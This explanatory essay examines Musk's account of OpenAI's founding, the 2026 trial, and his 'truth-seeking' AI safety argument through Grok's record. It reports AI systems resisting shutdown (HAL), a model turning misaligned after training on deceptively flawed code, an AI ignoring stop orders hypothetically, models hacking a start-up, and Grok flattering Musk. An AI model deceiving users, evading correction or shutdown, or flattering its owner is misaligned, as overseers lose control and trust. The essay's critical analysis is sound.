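OpenAI said in March 2024 that it had raised less than $45 million from Musk and more than $90 million from other donors, so the first claim was more than double the documented amount. By those figures, Musk gave at most a third of the donations, although Associated Press' *Elon Musk tells his side of OpenAI's beginnings* (2026) describes the early nonprofit as "primarily funded by Musk". Musk still gave a lot of money early on, when the laboratory had little other support.

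### What "open" meant

Musk told Carlson that the "open" in OpenAI stood for open source, the practice of publishing software so that anyone can inspect and reuse it. OpenAI's certificate of incorporation, from December 2015, contained a more limited commitment to seek to open-source its technology for the public benefit "when applicable".

An email exchange from 2 January 2016, which OpenAI published in 2024, is more awkward for Musk. He replied "Yup" to an email in which Sutskever wrote that it would make sense for OpenAI to become less open as it got closer to building powerful AI. Sutskever explained that "Open" meant everyone should benefit from the finished technology, and that it was "totally OK to not share the science".

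A one-word email is weak evidence that Musk agreed after careful thought, and Sutskever also said that sharing everything was the right strategy for now. Still, Musk knew within a month of the launch that his chief scientist expected OpenAI's openness to end, and he didn't object. He was right that it had ended by 2023. When OpenAI released GPT-4 that March, it did not disclose the model's size or training methods.

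### Musk's departure

Musk took part in the first discussions about changing OpenAI, although his remark about taking his eye off the ball suggests that it changed while he was busy elsewhere.

By 2017 the founders believed they needed far more computing power than donations could buy, and they discussed setting up a for-profit company. Musk wanted to own a majority of the shares, control the board initially and be chief executive. That September his staff registered a company for the purpose. Sutskever and Greg Brockman, another co-founder, objected on 20 September. They reminded Musk that he had helped start OpenAI to prevent an AI dictatorship, and told him that his terms would allow him to become a dictator if he chose. Musk answered that he had had enough. He said they could leave and start something themselves or continue with OpenAI as a nonprofit, but he would stop funding it until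 they committed to stay.

Early in 2018 Musk endorsed a proposal to attach OpenAI to Tesla, which he called the only path with any hope of matching Google. The others refused, and he left the board in February. OpenAI's announcement mentioned only a possible conflict of interest with Tesla's work on AI, which the Associated Press repeated in its report on the Carlson interview. That explanation was true, but it concealed the struggle over control. In March 2023 the news site Semafor had revealed Musk's offer to run the laboratory (Fortune, 2023), so Carlson could have asked about it.

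None of this means that Musk agreed to OpenAI creating a for-profit subsidiary in March 2019 or taking $1 billion from Microsoft that July. He had wanted a company that he controlled, and he didn't control this one. His ultimatum had also offered to let OpenAI continue as a nonprofit. Some evidence from the other side helps him. In November 2017 Brockman wrote in his private journal that it would be wrong to take the nonprofit from Musk by converting it without him.

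Musk went too far in suggesting that Microsoft might control OpenAI. In November 2023 the nonprofit's board dismissed Altman without asking Microsoft, which a controlling owner would be unlikely to allow. But Microsoft offered jobs to Altman and his staff, and he was back in charge within five days, so Musk was right that Microsoft had a very strong say.

### The trial in Oakland

Musk sued in 2024, accusing Altman and Brockman of betraying the nonprofit's mission, and the case reached a federal jury in late April 2026. He was the first witness. Reuters' *Key takeaways from Musk's testimony at OpenAI trial* (2026) reported that he testified for more than seven hours over three days. In *Musk Testifies Altman 'Looting' OpenAI Charity For Own Gain*, Atkins (2026) reported that Musk said he had given his $38 million on the condition that OpenAI remain a nonprofit. He sought more than $150 billion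 in damages from OpenAI and Microsoft.

Bloomberg Tax's *Musk Recounts Losing Trust in Motives of OpenAI's Other Leaders* (2026) quotes Musk as saying that a for-profit arm was acceptable if it helped the nonprofit, but that it "can't become the main thing". This position is coherent but hard to reconcile with his 2017 demand for most of the shares in such a company. He also told jurors that keeping AI out of the hands of people who wanted to profit from it was the only way to stop it "killing us all". Axios' *Musk casts himself as AI's good guy in testimony vs. OpenAI* (2026) reports that he later acknowledged that his own AI company, xAI, is for-profit.

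OpenAI's lawyer William Savitt told the jury that Musk had lost a power struggle and was suing out of "sour grapes". The company's side said he had wanted "the keys to the kingdom", according to Arab News' *Musk testifies at OpenAI trial it's not OK to 'loot a charity'* (2026). Brockman and Altman both testified about his demands for control. Altman said that when the founders asked what would happen to that control if Musk died, Musk suggested it might pass to his children.

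On 18 May the jury found that Musk had sued too late. Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers accepted the finding and dismissed his claims, and Musk said he would appeal. The jurors never had to decide whether Altman and Brockman had broken a promise to him, and Page's remark played no part in the result. The time limit for such claims generally starts once a person knows, or ought to know, about the supposed wrong, so the jury evidently thought Musk had been watching OpenAI closely enough to sue years earlier.

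## What was TruthGPT, and would a truth-seeking AI be safe?

TruthGPT was Musk's name for a planned chatbot, which he later released as Grok. He told Carlson it would be safe because an AI trying to understand the universe would find people too interesting to wipe out. The argument doesn't work as he stated it, because developers can't yet be sure of giving an AI the goal they choose, and being interesting hasn't protected other animals from people. Musk's warning against teaching AI to deceive was more convincing, though his own company has struggled to keep Grok truthful.

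### The third option

Musk had been using the name TruthGPT for two months by the time of the interview. gHacks' *Elon Musk's latest project* reproduces his tweet of 17 February 2023, "What we need is TruthGPT." In the interview he described two heavyweights in AI, Microsoft with OpenAI and Google with DeepMind. According to the newsletter Botified, Carlson said that the world seemed to need a third option, and Musk agreed to create one, though he admitted he was starting very late. Botified's writer thought the exchange sounded rehearsed. Musk had already registered X.AI Corp. before the interview.

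Musk gave two reasons for building TruthGPT. The first was his complaint that political correctness was teaching chatbots to lie. The second was safety, since he said an AI that cared about understanding the universe was "unlikely to annihilate humans because we are an interesting part of the universe". He connected the two by saying that training an AI to be deceptive was a path to "AI dystopia", TheWrap reported.

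### Were chatbots trained to lie?

ChatGPT did lean left in early 2023. In *The Political Biases of ChatGPT*, published the month before the interview, David Rozado gave it 15 multiple-choice tests of political orientation, and 14 placed it on the left. That August, Fabio Motoki and colleagues reported asking it 62 political questions 100 times each, with and without telling it to answer as an average Democrat or Republican. Its default answers were much closer to the ones it gave as a Democrat.

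Training probably contributed to this. In *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?* (2023), Shibani Santurkar and colleagues compared models' answers with American opinion polls. Models trained only to predict text tended to answer like people with lower incomes and moderate politics. OpenAI models also trained on human ratings of their answers responded more like liberal, well-educated people.

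Musk was therefore right about the slant, and probably right that training contributed to it. But lying means saying what you believe is false, whereas a chatbot that supports a carbon tax is taking a side on a disputed policy. OpenAI had also said in February 2023 that it instructed raters in its guidelines not to favour any political group, and that any bias that still emerged was a bug.

A better example for Musk came in February 2024, when an attempt to avoid one kind of bias made Google's Gemini misrepresent history. It drew German soldiers of 1943 as Black and Asian people. Google explained that it had tuned the program to show a range of people without allowing for cases where that made no sense.

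If a left-wing slant proved that a model was untruthful, though, Grok would be untruthful too. AllSides' *A.I. IS left-wing and biased against conservatives, study confirms* (2024) reports that all 24 models tested, including Grok, gave largely progressive answers. Harrison (2025) describes a Stanford study in which more than 10,000 Americans judged the slant of 24 models' answers to 30 political questions. They thought only OpenAI's models leaned further left than xAI's. A short instruction to be neutral made many of the models seem more balanced.

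Later versions of Grok moved towards the political centre but remained to the left of it. In July 2025, the software-testing company Promptfoo put 2,500 political statements to four models for *Evaluating political bias in LLMs*. All four came out left of centre, with Grok 4 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 nearest the middle and OpenAI's GPT-4.1 furthest from it. Grok was also harsher on Musk's companies than the other models. The Washington Post tested six leading models in 2026, and The Decoder reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 gave the most slanted answers. Grok still leaned left more often than not, while Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro presented both sides in 93 per cent of cases.

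Grok does better on a different measure. Anthropic wrote 1,350 pairs of prompts on 150 topics, with each pair asking for the same kind of help from opposite political sides. AI models then graded whether the two answers were equally good. eWeek reported scores of 97 per cent for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 96 for Grok 4, and 95 and 94 for two of Anthropic's own models. A chatbot can evidently treat both sides fairly when people ask it for help and still pick left-wing answers when researchers make it choose. Few people use chatbots to fill in political questionnaires, so the paired prompts are probably more relevant in practice.

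By October 2025 OpenAI had adopted much the same aim as Musk. Its *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) opens by saying that ChatGPT shouldn't have political bias in any direction.

### The argument for safety

Set out in steps, the argument Musk gave Carlson runs roughly as follows:

1. A developer can build an AI whose main aim is to understand the universe.
2. An AI with that aim will find people interesting.
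3. An AI that finds people interesting will not destroy them.
4. So an AI built this way will be safe.

The conclusion is too strong, because people could survive and still be miserable or captive. Musk evidently hoped for more than survival. In July 2023 he said that a maximally curious AI would be "pro-humanity", because a universe with people in it is more interesting than one without. He also called this "the best thing I can come up with" for AI safety, which is more modest than he sounded on television.

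Both remarks appear in *Contra The xAI Alignment Plan* (Astral Codex Ten, 2023), where the blogger Scott Alexander argued that the plan wouldn't work and would be bad if it did.

Alexander's doubt about whether it would work applies to alignment in general. Developers train a modern AI by rewarding some behaviour and discouraging the rest, rather than by writing a goal into it, and many different goals can produce the behaviour they reward. Alexander imagined an AI that passes every test of curiosity by exploring the jungles of Guatemala and sending probes to Neptune's moons. The actual goal it learned in training might be complete knowledge of every atom in the solar system. Once it was powerful enough, it could achieve that most easily by emptying the solar system.

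Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who argue that superintelligence would probably kill everyone, also object in *More on Some of the Plans We Critiqued in the Book* that nobody knows how to engineer exact desires into AI. OpenAI and Anthropic face this problem as much as Musk does, but failure would be harder to correct under his plan than under most others. As Alexander pointed out, if an AI that follows orders starts doing something terrible, its owner can tell it to stop. An AI that only wants to satisfy its curiosity has no particular reason to listen.

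Even if Musk got exactly the AI he wanted, its curiosity might not keep people safe. Alexander observed that scientists are very curious about fruit flies, and the flies usually fare badly. A curious AI might let half of humanity flourish and make the other half suffer as a control group. It might decide that simulated people took fewer resources to study, or lose interest in us once it had learned all it wanted to know.

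Musk offered Carlson a kinder comparison. Roth, in *Elon Musk claims to be working on 'TruthGPT'*, reported him saying that humans could hunt down all the chimpanzees but are glad they exist and try to protect their habitats. Musk has since reused this comparison, but it does come from the 2023 interview. He had also used chimpanzees to show why something smarter than people would be dangerous.

The history of chimpanzees fits the warning better. Perhaps a million of them lived in Africa in 1900, and probably fewer than 300,000 do now, mostly because people wanted their forests or their meat. American laboratories also experimented on them for decades because they resemble humans closely enough to be informative. The National Institutes of Health ended its support for that research only in 2015, largely because people had come to care about the animals' welfare, not because they had lost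 interest in them.

Musk could answer that people are most interesting when they are free, just as a naturalist learns more from animals in a forest than in a zoo. Leaving people free may help answer some questions, but a machine trying to understand the universe would have many others. For Musk's argument to hold, the machine would always have to find studying free people more interesting than anything else it could do with the Earth's energy and materials.

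The word "truth-seeking" makes the plan sound safer than it is, because people associate truthfulness with good character. But accurate beliefs are useful to almost anyone with a goal, including a burglar who wants to know when a family will be on holiday. *maximal curiousity is not useful*, a post on the forum LessWrong, similarly argues that people mostly want truth because it helps them make predictions and so get what they already want. Some philosophers think that a mind which understood everything would also grasp what is right, but even if they are correct, the mind would still have to care about doing what is right.

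Musk avoided explicit moral rules because somebody would have to decide whose morality to use. Alexander sympathized, since he didn't want one city's professional class to make that choice permanently. But choosing curiosity as an AI's ruling value is also a moral decision, and Musk would be the one making it.

His warning about deception is more convincing. People have a chance to stop an AI that tells the truth about its plans, but one that has learned to deceive can pass safety tests by lying. *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), by Jan Betley and colleagues, provides some support for the warning. The researchers trained GPT-4o on 6,000 coding examples in which the assistant inserted security flaws without telling the user. When they then asked the model a selection of unrelated questions, it gave alarming answers about 20 per cent of the time, and sometimes said that AI should enslave humans.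 The effect disappeared when the user in the examples had asked for insecure code for a class, so that the assistant deceived nobody. Training a chatbot to be tactful about politics is very different from training it to sabotage people's code, but the result suggests that deception can spread from one task to others.

### What Musk says now

In 2026 Musk gave the same advice in two long interviews, while sounding much less sure that people would stay in charge.

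In The Economist's *The full-length interview with Elon Musk* (July 2026), Musk said that being "maximally truth-seeking" and curious was the most important thing for AI safety. He also said that AI should have good values, care about humanity and want people to be happy. Adding those values fixes the argument by making curiosity almost unnecessary. If developers can make an AI care about people, they don't need it to find people interesting, and if they can't, they probably can't make it curious in the right way either.

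Asked whether humans would still be in control in ten years, Musk thought it unlikely and repeated his comparison with chimpanzees. He wouldn't say whether he stood by his earlier estimates of the risk of human extinction and, when pressed, talked about the eventual heat death of the universe. His philosophy now was to "enjoy the ride", and he sometimes thought that if there were a stop button, "we probably shouldn't press it." Three years earlier he had told Carlson that governments needed an off switch. The News International's *Musk says 'enjoy the ride' on AI, hours before control crisis* (2026) noted that he recorded the interview a day before OpenAI disclosed that its models had hacked a start-up. The Economist's own article, *Elon Musk gives future-gazing vision for humanity*, remarked that his optimism conveniently served his interests.

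The second interview was with Musk's biographer, Walter Isaacson, and came out on 20 October as an episode of Isaacson's podcast. Isaacson says in *Musk tells Isaacson "AI and robots" will need to fix deficit* (Allen, 2026) that he started the podcast to press the people building AI about its dangers. In Huxiu's Chinese version of the interview, Musk illustrates his worry about lying with HAL 9000, the computer that runs the spaceship in *2001: A Space Odyssey*. HAL has orders to take the astronauts to their destination and to hide the mission's purpose from them. Musk says HAL follows both orders by delivering the astronauts dead, and he concludes that an AI should never be forced to lie.

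HAL is an odd example of the value of truth-seeking. It knows more of the truth about the mission than the waking astronauts do, but it still tries to kill them. It lacks any concern for their lives that outweighs its orders. Musk also leaves out that HAL starts killing after it learns the astronauts are thinking of disconnecting it, so the story is at least as much about a machine that resists being switched off as about one that has to lie.

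Musk told Isaacson that a superintelligent AI probably wouldn't bother to rule people, just as people don't manage the daily lives of chimpanzees in a nature reserve. But the chimpanzees have no say in where people set the reserve's boundaries.

Musk has also changed his mind about oversight. He told both interviewers that rival companies should test each other's models for a week or so before release, because they have the expertise and a strong incentive to find faults. Governments would step in if a company ignored a serious danger. This plan would be quicker to set up than the regulator he had proposed in 2023. Rivals would probably be good at finding problems, but they would also have an incentive to exaggerate them, and the plan needs trust that barely exists. Musk told Isaacson that it would be hard to include Sam Altman's OpenAI, though he had told The Economist, "if we have to talk,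 we'll talk."

### From TruthGPT to Grok

Musk dropped the name TruthGPT but kept the idea. He launched xAI on 12 July 2023 with the stated goal of understanding the true nature of the universe, and the company released Grok to a limited group of users that November. xAI bought X, formerly Twitter, in March 2025, and SpaceX bought xAI in February 2026. According to The Economist, the business is now called SpaceXAI.

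Grok has often contradicted its owner. In June 2025 it told a user that right-wing political violence in the United States had been more frequent and deadly than left-wing violence since 2016. Most counts of deaths from extremist attacks supported at least the claim that it had been deadlier. Musk called the answer a "major fail", said Grok was parroting the legacy media, and promised to work on it. A few days later he said xAI would use Grok to rewrite all human knowledge and then retrain it on the result. Grok's contradictions of Musk are good evidence of truth-seeking, but his efforts to correct it afterward are not.

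People at xAI had by then already interfered with Grok's answers at least twice. In February 2025 users found an instruction for Grok to ignore sources saying that Musk or Donald Trump spread misinformation. A senior engineer blamed a new employee who had come from OpenAI, and the company removed the line. On 14 May Grok began bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa, a baseless claim that Musk had himself promoted, in reply to posts about baseball and other unrelated subjects. xAI said an unauthorized change to Grok's instructions had directed it to give a specific response on a political topic. Musk had accused OpenAI of doing something similar. xAI did not name the person responsible, but it started publishing Grok's instructions so that outsiders could check them.

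In early July xAI told Grok, in its published instructions, not to shy away from politically incorrect claims as long as they were well substantiated. On 8 July Grok praised Hitler, made antisemitic accusations and called itself "MechaHitler". Musk said Grok had been too compliant and too eager to please its users. xAI apologized and blamed an update that for 16 hours had made Grok echo the posts it was answering, including extremist ones. Yudkowsky and Soares said the episode showed that nobody can engineer exact desires into AI. They noted Musk's complaint that he had tried to fix the problem through Grok's instructions but found that it lay in the underlying model.

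They are probably right about the general problem, but xAI's explanation points to a more ordinary mistake. The company changed the instructions of a chatbot that millions of people could see, apparently without testing the change properly. The incident is better evidence of how carefully xAI was working than of how a superintelligent AI would behave.

Musk presented the next version, Grok 4, the following evening. Hetzner (2025), in *Elon Musk says even if AI ultimately proves bad for humanity*, reported him saying that AI would "most likely" be good for people, and that he would still like to be around to see it if it wasn't. Within days, users noticed that Grok 4 sometimes looked up Musk's opinion when asked for its own on contested subjects. When the programmer Simon Willison asked which side it supported in the Israeli–Palestinian conflict, it searched X for Musk's posts before answering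 "Israel". Its instructions did not tell it to do this. xAI explained that Grok reasoned that as an AI it had no opinion, but knew that xAI had made it, and so looked for what the company or Musk had said. The company then told it to rely on its own independent analysis. This episode counts more than the others against the idea of a truth-seeking Grok, because no rogue employee or hostile user was involved.

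That November, Grok told users that Musk was fitter than LeBron James and had one of the greatest minds in history. Musk blamed "adversarial prompting", although some of the questions were ordinary. *Elon Musk Just Said Something About AI That's Literally Incomprehensible* (Landymore, 2026) adds that Musk used Grok to produce an online encyclopedia that cited neo-Nazis.

Grok's worst harm had little to do with truth. Around New Year 2026, people used it to make large numbers of sexualized pictures of real women, and some of children. Indonesia and Malaysia blocked Grok, and the British regulator Ofcom opened an investigation into X. In mid-January X said it had stopped Grok from editing photographs of real people to put them in revealing clothing. Curiosity about the universe would not have kept Grok from making the sexualized pictures. It needed a rule about how to treat people, and Musk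 had hoped to do without such rules.

### The charge of inconsistency

Reporters had reason to hold the pause letter against Musk, since a pause would certainly have helped a company that was starting late. But he didn't break the letter's terms, which applied only to systems more powerful than GPT-4. By xAI's own figures, the first Grok scored 73 per cent on MMLU, a widely used test of general knowledge, against 86 per cent for GPT-4. In July 2023 Musk said he would still pause the development of superintelligence if he could, but that this didn't seem realistic.

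Musk gave Isaacson a fuller answer. According to Huxiu, he said that no one person could stop AI, so he could either watch or take part, and taking part might let him steer it somewhere better. That is a respectable argument, and people at Anthropic and OpenAI have made similar ones. The best reason to distrust it is Musk's own account of his earlier attempt. He had already started one laboratory, OpenAI, to make AI safer, and he told The Economist that OpenAI, and then Anthropic after it split off, had sped AI up, which he had never intended.

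In August 2026 Musk told staff at Cursor, a coding company SpaceX had bought, that AI would inevitably become impossible to control and that SpaceX therefore had to build it before others did. Landymore called this incomprehensible, asking why it matters who builds an AI that nobody can control. It could matter a great deal if the first builder's choices shape what the AI later values, as parents influence children they will eventually be unable to control. But Musk's case would then depend on his company being better than its rivals at giving an AI good values, and so far Grok gives little reason to think it is.
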